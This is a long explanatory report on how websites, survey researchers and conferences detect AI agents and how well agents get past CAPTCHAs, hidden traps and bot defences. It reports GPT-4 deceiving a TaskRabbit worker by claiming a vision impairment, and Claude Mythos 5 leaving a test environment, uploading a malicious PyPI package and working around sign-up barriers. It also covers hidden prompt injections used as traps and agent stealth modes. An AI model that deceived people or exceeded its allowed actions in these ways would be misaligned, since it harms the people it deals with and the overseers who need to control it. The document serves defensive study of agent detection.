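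Most of the evidence for shibboleth traps comes from laboratory tests in which every attacker was one of the candidate models. The most capable proprietary models are poorly represented because their safeguards made them refuse the attack tasks. The researchers could include Claude Opus 5 only through a special access programme for security work. They also refined the traps on models from the same group of 15 that they used in the final tests, so an unfamiliar model might be harder to identify.

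A small live deployment has recorded some real attacks. In one, the trap identified the attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The researchers had used neither the model nor the harness in the laboratory. They describe such findings as sparse and plan a larger network of honeypots.

Pasquini and colleagues call deception "a depreciating asset" because a trick becomes less effective each time someone uses it and the details become public. They have published their code and are counting on the automated design process to produce new traps as models change. Tracebit expects its research to appear in models' training data soon.

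## Do invisible links, decoy pages and hidden instructions catch agents on ordinary websites?

Website owners set traps for automated visitors long before AI agents existed. One of the simplest is a form field hidden from people. A crude script fills in every field in the page's code, so the site rejects any form where the hidden field has been filled in. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), from the web standards body W3C, notes that popular publishing systems such as Drupal and WordPress support these fields. The hotel chain Hilton had one on a sign-in page, labelled "This field is for robots only. Please leave blank."

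A hidden link works much like this, except that visitors reveal themselves by following it. A site owner can also hide an instruction for a language model to follow. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* asked participants for general feedback at the end of an online survey, and included an instruction, in white text on the white background, to name hazelnut as their favourite ice cream flavour. The researchers excluded everyone who did, since a person who couldn't see the text had no reason to mention ice cream.

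### What an agent sees of a page

These traps work best on software that reads a page's code. The code contains every link, field and sentence, along with styling rules that tell the browser what to display and where. A program that ignores these rules can't tell hidden text from visible text. A screenshot shows the page after the browser has applied them, so an agent that works only from screenshots will miss white text on a white background, just as a person would.

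Many browsing agents use both a page's code and a screenshot, and some filter out hidden elements first. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) therefore advises survey researchers against setting text to zero opacity, because agents tend to miss it. It suggests using text in nearly the same colour as the background, text placed behind other elements, and hidden checkboxes with innocuous names. It also warns against letting participants see an injected instruction, which could change how they behave.

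Some web pages already contain text addressed to AI readers, though little of it seems meant to detect them. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, cite two scans that found tens of thousands of pages with instructions for AI readers, most of which the tested models ignored. In October 2026 they compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to a Chrome browser with what the sites sent when the same software identified itself as an AI agent or crawler. They found text aimed at models on 77 sites, 76 of which sent the same text to browsers.

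A closer manual check found four sites that served text addressed to AI systems but did not send it to the browser. Two served documentation for coding agents, one served an introduction for AI readers, and a large news publisher served a bank's sponsored copy. None of these was a trap. Chen and colleagues skipped login and shopping-cart pages, where site owners might well want traps, and they looked for text, so they would not have counted an empty hidden field.

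### Cloudflare's maze

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a trap that uses hidden links to lead crawlers into a network of decoy pages. When Cloudflare detects unauthorised crawling on a participating site, it lets the visitor continue but adds invisible links to the pages the visitor receives. These links lead to pages that a language model wrote in advance, which link to more decoy pages. The text is unrelated to the site but factual, because Cloudflare didn't want to spread misinformation.

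Much of the maze's benefit comes from wasting the crawler's computing time on irrelevant text. The crawler's operator also gets no block message that might prompt a change of tactics. Cloudflare uses the maze to detect bots as well. It reasons that no person would go "four links deep into a maze of AI-generated nonsense", so it classes any visitor that does as a bot and uses the visit to train its detection systems.

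That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't identify AI agents. A conventional training crawler follows links without a model choosing them. An agent sent to book a flight has little reason to read four pages of unrelated science, and a fetcher that collects one page for a chatbot never reaches the second. Cloudflare also shows the links only to visitors it already suspects, so the maze can confirm a suspicion and help Cloudflare recognise similar crawlers elsewhere, but a visitor that passes for a person won't encounter it.

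When Cloudflare launched the Labyrinth, it didn't say how many crawlers the system had caught or how often it had misjudged a visitor. Cloudflare acknowledged that single hidden links had become less effective because bots now look for them. It expected a realistic network of pages to be harder to spot, but gave no test results.

### The unlisted domains

In August 2025 Cloudflare used decoy domains to investigate Perplexity, an AI search service. Customers had complained that Perplexity still described their pages after they had blocked both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and no public link led to. It gave each one a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots, and set its firewall to block Perplexity's two declared names.

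Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains, and Perplexity answered with details of their content, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). When the firewall blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, more requests arrived from what looked like Chrome on a Mac, using addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Across its network, Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million such requests a day to Perplexity, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones.

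In the same test, by contrast, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare lifted the ban in robots.txt but showed a block page, ChatGPT stopped again, and no disguised visitor followed. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

In a reply quoted by Daring Fireball (2025), Perplexity said Cloudflare had either wanted "a clever publicity moment" or mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs automated browsers for its customers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. It also objected to being treated as a crawler. In statements quoted in iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, it argued that an assistant visits a page to answer a particular user's question,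 and that Cloudflare can't tell such an assistant from a malicious scraper.

The BrowserBase explanation casts doubt on the estimate of 3 to 6 million requests, which depends on a fingerprint that Cloudflare described only as a combination of machine learning and network signals. The explanation doesn't account for the decoy domains, whose contents appeared in Perplexity's answers. Cloudflare could therefore tell that Perplexity had obtained those pages without classifying any traffic, whichever company's browser fetched them.

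The argument about users is stronger, because Cloudflare itself prompted the visits by asking Perplexity about the domains. The test shows that Perplexity would fetch a page for a user after the page's owner had refused it access, but not that it collected such pages unprompted. The method also works only if the investigator already suspects a particular service and that service answers questions about what it has read.

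### Hidden questions in surveys

Online surveys often pay respondents, which gives people a reason to send an agent in their place. Researchers have long included hidden questions that only a bot would answer, but a review of survey fraud research, *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research*, lists these questions among techniques that are "no longer effective". Researchers also use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch people who aren't reading.

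An agent that reads every word can easily pass an attention check. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, PNAS, 2025) describes an agent that answers as an invented person with a consistent background. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Another question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time, and seven of nine other models also did so. The study didn't test hidden instructions.

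Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that getting through one survey is much easier than remaining on a survey platform undetected. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch track respondents' identities, devices and behaviour across many surveys, so an agent would have to stay credible in all of them. They also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code, which prevents others from checking the results. PNAS rejected their reply, and two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. Still, they are right that Westwood showed what an agent could do but didn't measure how many agents were taking surveys.

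In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 detection tests into one survey and had 211 people take it in person to measure how often each test mistook a human for an agent. Seven of the tests were no use, either because agents passed them or because more than 16% of the people failed them.

The five good tests included two hidden instructions in transparent text, one for a multiple-choice question and one for a written answer. The others were an analysis of typing patterns, a "reverse shibboleth" (a task that tempts a model to show an ability most people lack) and reCAPTCHA, Google's system for scoring how human a visitor seems. These are the shares of each group that failed at least one of the five:

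| Who answered | Flagged as possible AI |
|---|---|
| 211 people, in person | 2.4% |
| Three commercial agents, working alone | 100% |
| ChatGPT Atlas, with a person helping | 66.7% |
| Six custom agents, built without knowledge of the tests | 100% |
| One custom agent, built with full knowledge of the tests | 0% (reCAPTCHA not counted) |
| 200 respondents on Prolific | 6.0% |
| 100 respondents on Amazon's MTurk | 41.0% |

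Typing patterns alone exposed every run of the commercial agents working by themselves, so hidden text caught no additional runs. It helped more on the survey platforms. On Prolific, the multiple-choice instruction raised the number of flagged respondents from five to twelve. The instruction for a written answer flagged no additional respondents on any of the seven platforms, but it flagged one more person among those who took the survey in person.

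A flagged respondent may be a person who copied the question into a chatbot, along with the hidden instruction. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Researchers had mistaken people for bots even before agents were a concern. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes respondents who looked automated but were people abroad with poor English, answering surveys for money.

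The share of suspect answers varies by supplier. In a study funded by Prolific and using its detector, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. The detector flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*.

Zhang and colleagues are less worried than they might be about the agent that escaped every test, because it was slow and expensive. It took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. That would deter someone who wants the fee, but it would matter much less to a government trying to distort an opinion poll, one of the dangers Westwood describes. Because knowledge of the tests made such a difference, Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers vary them and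 keep developing new ones.

### Hidden instructions for peer reviewers

Hidden text has had its clearest success against people who give a document to a chatbot. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models, all of whom had chosen that policy or said they would accept it. To check compliance, the organisers compiled 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling a language model to use both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). A reviewer who pasted the chatbot's text into the form would unknowingly submit the two phrases.

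ICML's organisers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing on behalf of papers they had submitted, and the conference rejected all 497 of those papers.

Because the phrases were random, the organisers could calculate how often the trap would flag a review by coincidence. The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion, and they put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review covered by the ban at one in 10,000. This calculation didn't account for reviewers who found the hidden text and mentioned it, so a person also read every flagged review.

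The trap probably missed many violations. It was publicly known for almost the entire review period, and a reviewer could remove the phrases or write around them. Models also didn't always follow the instruction, although most did more than 80% of the time in ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline. In *Say Shibboleth*, no attack agent gave its true model name in response to an injected instruction to do so. ICML's instruction may have worked more often because it required only two harmless phrases in a review that the model was already writing.

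NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing eight of them, converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible. Auer assumed one paper's authors were trying to manipulate the review and at first rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second one. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports Auer's complaint that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support".

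### People who run into the traps

Hidden text is invisible only to people who view a page as its author expects. The University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility*, written for instructors who hide text in online quizzes, explains that a screen reader reads such text aloud to blind users, normally without announcing that it is tiny or the same colour as the background. Some people with low vision or dyslexia replace a page's colours and fonts with their own, which also reveals the text. A blind respondent who heard the request about hazelnut ice cream might well have complied, and the researchers would have discarded the answers as a bot's.

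The 2.4% error rate in the survey study doesn't show how often this happens, because if one person in a hundred used a screen reader, a sample of 211 would include only about two of them. Oregon also doesn't accept that disabled students should have to ask for a version without the trap. Some don't want to disclose a disability, and others may suddenly need a screen reader in the middle of a quiz.

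Digital.govt.nz's *CAPTCHA and accessibility*, guidance from the New Zealand government, offers a partial remedy for hidden form fields. It recommends hiding the field from screen readers too and, much as Hilton did, adding a label that tells anyone who still reaches the field to leave it blank. A crude script fills in the field anyway, but an AI agent can read the label, so a warning clear enough for a blind customer also tells the agent to leave the field blank.

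## Can AI agents solve CAPTCHAs?

Hidden links and fields catch visitors that don't notice they are hidden. A CAPTCHA is a visible task meant to be easier for people than for software, so the site treats a correct answer as a sign of a person. As software gets better at the task, the site must either let in more bots or set a harder task, which more people will fail.

A correct answer also shows only that someone or something solved the puzzle. The solver may not be whoever sends the next request.

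### From distorted letters to hidden scores

Luis von Ahn and three colleagues set out the idea of the CAPTCHA in a 2003 paper. The usual CAPTCHA then was a word in distorted letters, which people could read and text-recognition software could not. In 2014 Google reported that its own software could read the most distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Deep learning removed people's advantage, and designers moved from "hard-to-read" to "hard-to-reason" puzzles, according to *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026).

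In December of that year Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which asks visitors to tick a box and shows suspicious ones a grid of pictures, where they might have to pick out every traffic light. In 2016 researchers at Columbia University wrote a program that solved about 71% of the grids. In 2024 Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that they could solve them all. Both teams used image-recognition software built for the task, so conventional programs could solve the grids before browsing agents became common.

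Interactive puzzles require an action as well as an answer. A visitor might drag a jigsaw piece into a gap, rotate an object or click several icons in a given order. The site can check the result and also record how the visitor moved.

Many visitors now see no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, scores each visit between 0 and 1 for how human it seems, and the site decides what to do with the score. Other services run a hidden check first and show a puzzle only to visitors that seem suspicious. An agent passes or fails these checks based on the traces it leaves, and its skill at puzzles may never be tested.

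Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could acquire resources by itself. GPT-4 couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, but with some help from the researchers, it got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

In July 2025, a user watched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's cloud browsing agent, click through an "I am not a robot" check while explaining that the step was necessary to prove it was not a bot. The agent didn't face a puzzle in this case either, because the hidden check had found nothing suspicious enough to trigger one.

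### Agents on interactive puzzles

In May 2025 interactive puzzles still stopped most agents. For *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 225 puzzles of 20 types. They couldn't collect commercial CAPTCHAs, so human designers and GPT-4o made the pictures. They left out distorted text and simple picture sorting, which ordinary software could already solve. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, OpenAI's o3 model running in a harness called Browser Use, solved 40.0%. None of the other eight models in that harness solved more than 25%.

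Each of those agent scores may be based on only 20 puzzles. Each agent went through the 20 types once, and nearly all the scores are multiples of 5%, so a score of 40% probably means the agent solved 8 puzzles. The gap between the agents and humans is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the weaker models is unreliable.

Luo and colleagues also counted the steps a puzzle requires. One puzzle shows a duck, an umbrella, a key and a tree, and the visitor has to click them in that order in a larger picture. A person counted three steps. On a similar puzzle, o3 counted five because it treated memorising the order and checking the page after each click as separate steps. The researchers call this overthinking and suggest that people have an advantage because they have seen many such puzzles before.

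A year later the best model could solve most interactive puzzles under easy conditions. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, short for Humanity's Last Line of Verification, published tests of eight models in June. The benchmark has ten families of puzzle:

- typing a short distorted code
- clicking icons in a given order
- clicking objects in a photograph in a given order
- dragging a slider until a gap closes
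- dragging a jigsaw piece into place
- choosing the patch that completes a picture
- selecting every picture of a given category
- swapping tiles to restore a scrambled picture
- moving pieces on a board to make five in a row
- solving a small sum or logic problem

The agents first tried all ten CAPTCHA families on a clean page, then on pages with other content, some of it misleading. Five families also had a harder version, with smaller margins for error or more similar choices. In the last condition, which covered eight families, a correct answer counted only if the recorded actions supported it. For example, a drag had to show continuous movement, and a scrambled picture had to be rearranged through legal swaps.

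These are the average solve rates of the five strongest models:

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

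The last two columns leave out some families, so the 90.0% isn't quite the right baseline for them. On the five families with harder versions, Opus 4.6 fell from an average of almost 98% on a clean page to 62.0%. On the eight families with action checks, it fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead.

All five of these models read at least 97% of the distorted-text codes on a clean page. Clicking icons in order was the hardest type of CAPTCHA on average. Opus 4.6 succeeded 55.5% of the time, and no other model exceeded 33%. Restoring scrambled pictures was nearly as hard on average, although Opus 4.6 succeeded 96.5% of the time. Opus 4.6 solved 63% of the five-in-a-row puzzles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 88%.

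Some of the individual scores look unreliable. GPT-5.4 restored 36.5% of the scrambled pictures without action checks and 50.25% with them, although a check can only turn a pass into a failure. Its slider score rose from 68.5% to 100% when the page was cluttered. Song and colleagues ran the conditions in separate batches, so chance or small differences in set-up may explain such jumps, but they can't explain why Opus 4.6's score fell by more than 60 points when action checks were added.

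### Recognition and action

Song and colleagues found that failures varied with the strength of the model, and that better models had more trouble acting precisely than seeing what the puzzle showed. The weakest models misread letters or categories. Mid-strength models often found the right object but clicked beside it or dragged too far. The strongest mostly lost track of their progress in puzzles that required several actions, such as which icons they had already clicked. Others detected that an attempt had failed but repeated it with the same coordinates.

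Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaArena*, complicate that explanation. In September they published results for people and agents on the same 4,000 puzzles, using the 20 types from *Open CaptchaWorld*. The agents had only screenshots to go by and at most 15 steps per puzzle. Two human annotators averaged 94.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 55.6% and GPT-5.4 49.4%. The averages conceal very large differences between types:

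| Puzzle | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the named animal | 98.0% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Select the right pictures in a three-by-three grid | 65.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Place a dot at an exact point | 100% | 63.0% | 88.5% |
| Match the rotation of an object | 100% | 70.0% | 22.0% |
| Slide a piece into position | 99.5% | 40.0% | 13.5% |
| Add up the dice in a picture | 83.0% | 22.5% | 9.0% |
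| Select the right patches of a divided picture | 73.5% | 12.5% | 9.0% |

These models still have trouble counting many small objects and judging which patches contain part of something, and both tasks are largely problems of recognition. Difficulty with movement could explain the slider results, but it doesn't explain why both models usually failed the dice, where the visitor only has to type a number. GPT-5.4 could also place a dot accurately in most cases.

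Some of agents' trouble with movement may come from the harness, the software around the model. In *CaptchaArena*, a drag is a single command with a start and an end, so the model can't control the path between them. If other harnesses work the same way, a site that inspects the path is partly testing the harness, and a new model could fail even if it is no worse at puzzles.

People solved 65.5% of the picture grids and the two models solved 62.5% and 64.0%, so the grids no longer separate people from agents. The patches separate them better, but more than a quarter of people would fail at the first attempt. The slider does best of the seven, rejecting one person in 200 and stopping Gemini 3.5 Flash 60% of the time.

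A site can't easily make the first attempt final, because honest visitors make mistakes. If each try is independent, a visitor that solves 40% of puzzles has about a 92% chance of getting through within five tries. Agents that repeat the same mistake will do worse, but even the slider is a much weaker barrier when visitors can keep trying.

### Are these scores the current limit?

None of the benchmark results so far covers the strongest models of autumn 2026. The newest commercial model in either *HLL* or *CaptchaArena*, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May. *CaptchaAgent* (October 2026) reports a best result of 46.8% on *Open CaptchaWorld*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because that model dates from 2025, the result isn't evidence that agents have barely improved since o3's 40%.

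Scores depend as much on the puzzles as on the date. GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% on the clean pages of *HLL* and 49.4% in *CaptchaArena*. In the study that Chen, Zhai and colleagues published in March, a model trained to solve CAPTCHAs reached 84.2%, compared with 56.8% for GPT-5.4. Tests of general-purpose models therefore understate what an attacker with a specialised solver could do.

*Open CaptchaWorld* and *CaptchaArena* provide the closest comparison over time, since they use the same 20 CAPTCHA types and have nearly identical human scores. The best score by a general-purpose model rose from 40.0% to 69.2% in about 16 months. This rate of improvement is only approximate because *CaptchaArena* used new puzzles and a different agent interface.

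All these benchmarks test only the visible puzzle, not the hidden scoring that live services add. An agent that solves 70% of a benchmark's puzzles therefore might not pass 70% of the CAPTCHAs it meets on the web. This caveat doesn't cover tests of installed products.

A more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, encountered a real CAPTCHA by accident when a misconfigured test left it connected to the internet. This was the model that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. It needed an account to upload the package, and a CAPTCHA on the sign-up page stumped it, according to *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026). According to a description quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the model had to find the shape that didn't match the others, but it kept returning to the same images and doubting its conclusions until the challenge expired.

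This looks like the overthinking that Luo and colleagues noticed in o3, though this model is far stronger. It also suggests that some laboratory scores overstate how well models would do on real sites. Song and colleagues allowed up to 20 minutes per puzzle, so a model that needs most of that time could score well in their benchmark but fail on a site whose challenges expire sooner.

The CAPTCHA only delayed Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that the model later registered an account and published three versions of the package. The need for an email address had also held it up. To get one, it first looked for ways to pay for a phone number, including with cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. The test runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for an agent to fail a puzzle repeatedly and keep trying.

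### What the tests cost people

The human scores of 93% and 94% come from research settings, and *CaptchaArena* tested just two annotators. Ordinary users do worse. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of kinds then in use. Distorted text took them 9 to 15 seconds, and they got it right 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the version. Programs in earlier research had already solved such text in under a second with almost perfect accuracy, so by then it mainly delayed people.

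CAPTCHAs completely exclude some visitors. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* explains that blind people can't solve visual puzzles and that the audio alternatives are often hard to understand. People who are both deaf and blind can use neither. Puzzles that depend on fine movement are also hard for anyone who has a tremor or controls a computer without a mouse.

The action checks in *HLL* could make this worse. Song and colleagues did not report how people did on their puzzles, so nobody knows how many people the checks would reject. For example, a visitor who moves a slider with the keyboard may produce no drag. Before adopting such checks, a site would need to know the false positive rate as well as how far agents' scores fall.

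An agent might also be the best way for a disabled customer to use a site. If neither the agent nor the customer can solve the CAPTCHA, it keeps out a genuine customer.

### Why a solvable test can still be useful

Attackers have long been able to get past CAPTCHAs in bulk without AI by using commercial services that employ people to solve them. A bot forwards the puzzle, a worker types the answer and the bot submits it. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues found in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that a million solutions could cost as little as $1,000.

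Improving the puzzle cannot stop attackers from paying people to solve it, because a real person gives the answer. Motoyama and colleagues therefore judged CAPTCHAs by economics. A test is useful if a solution costs an attacker more than what the test protects is worth to them, even if people can be hired to solve every puzzle.

A CAPTCHA can deter people who are able to solve it every time, if solving it costs more than they expect to earn. Suppose a spammer wants a million accounts and expects to earn a twentieth of a cent from each, or $500 in all. At a tenth of a cent per solution, the CAPTCHAs would cost $1,000 and the scheme would lose money. The same CAPTCHA wouldn't deter a ticket reseller who expects to earn $50 from each purchase.

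An agent that sometimes fails has to pay for its failures too:

average cost per solution = cost per attempt ÷ solve rate

This assumes the visitor can keep trying. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, the o3 agent's run cost $66.40. If that covered all 225 puzzles, each attempt cost about 30 cents and each solution about 74 cents. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest cost per solution, at about 16 cents. If each agent's bill covered only 20 puzzles, these per-puzzle costs were more than ten times higher.

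Even 16 cents is 160 times the price that Motoyama and colleagues found for human labour. In 2025 a spammer with a million CAPTCHAs to solve had no financial reason to use a general-purpose agent. The human price is from 2010 and the model costs are from 2025, so the comparison is a poor guide to prices today. A small model trained for the task could be much cheaper to run than o3. As solving gets cheaper, CAPTCHAs will stop deterring the abuse that earns least per account.

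Slow solving also raises an attacker's costs. A solver that needs a minute per puzzle can open at most 1,440 accounts a day, so an attacker who wants a million must run many solvers at once. A site can raise those costs further by asking for a new solution after every few requests, but this also slows and annoys people who visit often.

None of this helps much against a visitor that needs to succeed only once. Mythos 5 needed only one account, and a tenth of a cent or a few hours of computing is trivial to an attacker with a valuable target. Survey researchers face an intermediate case. The custom agent that evaded every test in the survey study already cost far more to run than the fee it earned, so a CAPTCHA that added a few cents would make little difference.

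CAPTCHAs also hinder legitimate users. The traveller's agent from the Oslo example may stall when the airline shows it a puzzle, while a fraudster's bot buys the answer and continues. The traveller can take over the browser, solve the puzzle and hand control back. The airline then has a correct answer from a real person, even though the agent fills in the rest of the form.

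## Do the defences that websites run stop AI agents?

CAPTCHA benchmarks test agents on one visible puzzle at a time. Websites also use defences that most visitors never notice, often several at once. Two studies published in 2026 tested browsing agents against defences that any site owner can install, and a third counted how many popular sites block automated browsers.

### How the common defences work

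The oldest defence is robots.txt, which Martijn Koster devised in 1994. The site owner lists crawlers by name, along with the parts of the site each should avoid. A crawler that isn't listed should follow the rules marked with an asterisk, if there are any. *RFC 9309*, which specifies the format, says that crawlers are "requested to honor" these rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". An owner who wants to keep a page private needs a password or something similar, because listing the page in robots.txt reveals its address to anyone who reads the file.

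With user-agent filtering, the server reads the name in each request's user agent line and refuses any request that matches a list of unwanted bots. This stops a listed crawler that gives its real name, whether or not it reads robots.txt, but not software that sends an ordinary browser's name.

Proof of work makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before it gets the page. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* describes a free program that does this. The server sends the browser a challenge. The browser combines the challenge with one number after another and runs each combination through SHA-256 until the output begins with enough zeroes. It has to keep trying because nobody can predict SHA-256's output without computing it. The server checks the answer and returns a signed cookie, which the browser attaches to later requests.

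If the output, written in binary, must begin with k zeroes:

average number of attempts = 2ᵏ

With k = 16, the browser needs 65,536 attempts on average, while the server needs only one to check the answer. A person hardly notices a delay of a second or so, but the computation adds up for a crawler that must repeat it across a huge number of sites. The calculation doesn't test whether the visitor is human, since an agent's browser does it just as a person's browser does. The agent probably uses far more computation on the model's next decision.

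Turnstile is Cloudflare's alternative to the puzzle CAPTCHA. According to Cloudflare, it runs small tests in the visitor's browser, including proof of work, probes of the browser's features and checks for human behaviour. The visitor may have to tick a box or see nothing, depending on the settings and how risky the visit seems. A site can use Turnstile without sending its traffic through Cloudflare.

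### Six agents on ten websites

Fayolle and colleagues built ten versions of a honeysite, a simple page with a clock and a form. One version had no defences, seven had one type each, and two combined several. To succeed, an agent normally had to submit the form with a new code the page generated for each visit.

Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the researchers started 1,449 visits. Six agents made 1,079 of them, conventional tools made 330, and people made 40. OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and Crawl4AI ran on the researchers' own machines, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern ran in the cloud, and Browser Use ran in both places. Crawl4AI is more like a crawler than the other agents, so it only had to read the code from the page.

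Besides robots.txt, user-agent filtering, Anubis and Turnstile, the researchers tested reCAPTCHA v3 and Prosopo, an open-source CAPTCHA. They also tested two free Cloudflare controls together. Bot Fight Mode gives suspicious visitors a demanding calculation to solve, and Block AI Bots blocks known AI crawlers.

Every agent got past robots.txt, user-agent filtering and Anubis. The table shows which visitors got past the other defences when a site used only one of them:

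| Visitor | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Turnstile | Cloudflare's free controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome, Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome, Opus 4.5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Browser Use | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Browser Use, stealth mode | No | No | Yes | No |
| Skyvern | No | No (timed out) | Yes | Yes |
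| Crawl4AI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Crawl4AI, stealth mode | No | No | No | Yes |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected" mode | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scripted browsers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Simple download tools | No | No | No | Yes |

One combination of defences, Prosopo with robots.txt, user-agent filtering and Anubis, stopped exactly the agents that Prosopo had stopped alone. Another added robots.txt and user-agent filtering to Turnstile and Cloudflare's free controls. It stopped the agents that either Cloudflare defence had stopped alone, plus one version of Browser Use that had passed both. OpenClaw, with either Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, and Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 got past both combinations. Nearly all of the combinations' effect came from defences that worked just as well alone, though Fayolle and colleagues say that combining defences appears effective against most automated tools.

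ChatGPT Agent made 65 visits across ten sites, so each result in the table rests on a handful of attempts, and a "yes" is not a success rate. The results also combine two kinds of prompt. If an agent failed when told to behave like an ordinary user, the researchers could try again with a prompt that allowed it to work around the defence, although this did not improve the overall success rate.

Both prompts told agents to give up if they could not get in within 15 seconds or after one retry. With more time, agents might get into some of the sites where they failed, as Claude Mythos 5 eventually did with PyPI.

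The human visitors were the researchers themselves, who got past every defence. They made about four visits per site, from two computers, which is too little data to estimate how often the defences would block ordinary customers.

### Refusals, missed clicks and stealth modes

Prosopo stopped more agents than any other single defence, but some of them never tried to solve it. Claude for Chrome refused 20 times, citing safety rules against bypassing human-verification checks, and the researchers recorded each refusal as a block. The extension made 124 visits, and two of the ten sites used Prosopo, so refusals probably account for a large share of its failures on those two sites. A site can't count on such refusals, because they depend on how the agent's developer trained the model.

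Other agents tried to get past Prosopo and failed. Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 found the right place to click but failed to click it. Fayolle and colleagues attribute this to a less capable model, but the same model got past Prosopo in OpenClaw, so the harness or chance is a more likely explanation. Browser Use also had trouble clicking. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly, and sometimes went to Prosopo's own website and tried to open an account with invented details.

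Several agents offer a stealth mode meant to make them harder to detect. Browser Use passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's free controls in its normal mode but failed both in stealth mode, which sent its visits from network addresses that Cloudflare and Google already distrusted. With stealth mode on, Crawl4AI did worse on reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile but better on Cloudflare's controls. Fayolle and colleagues suggest that Crawl4AI's changes to its browser produced combinations of properties that real browsers rarely have.

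ChatGPT Agent failed at Turnstile differently, because it identifies itself by signing its requests. Turnstile never refused the agent, but the check didn't finish, and the agent eventually gave up or tried something else. Sometimes it went to the other honeysites and clicked buttons there, as if passing the check on one site might count on another.

Fayolle and colleagues think that something in the agent's HTTP headers, the details sent with each request, probably prevented a quick verification. They don't say whether the signature was involved. Skyvern and Browser Use, which don't sign their requests, passed Turnstile in their normal modes. Turnstile tries to separate people from automated visitors, so proving which company runs an agent doesn't necessarily help it pass. An agent that identifies itself can therefore do worse on a site set up like this one than an agent that doesn't.

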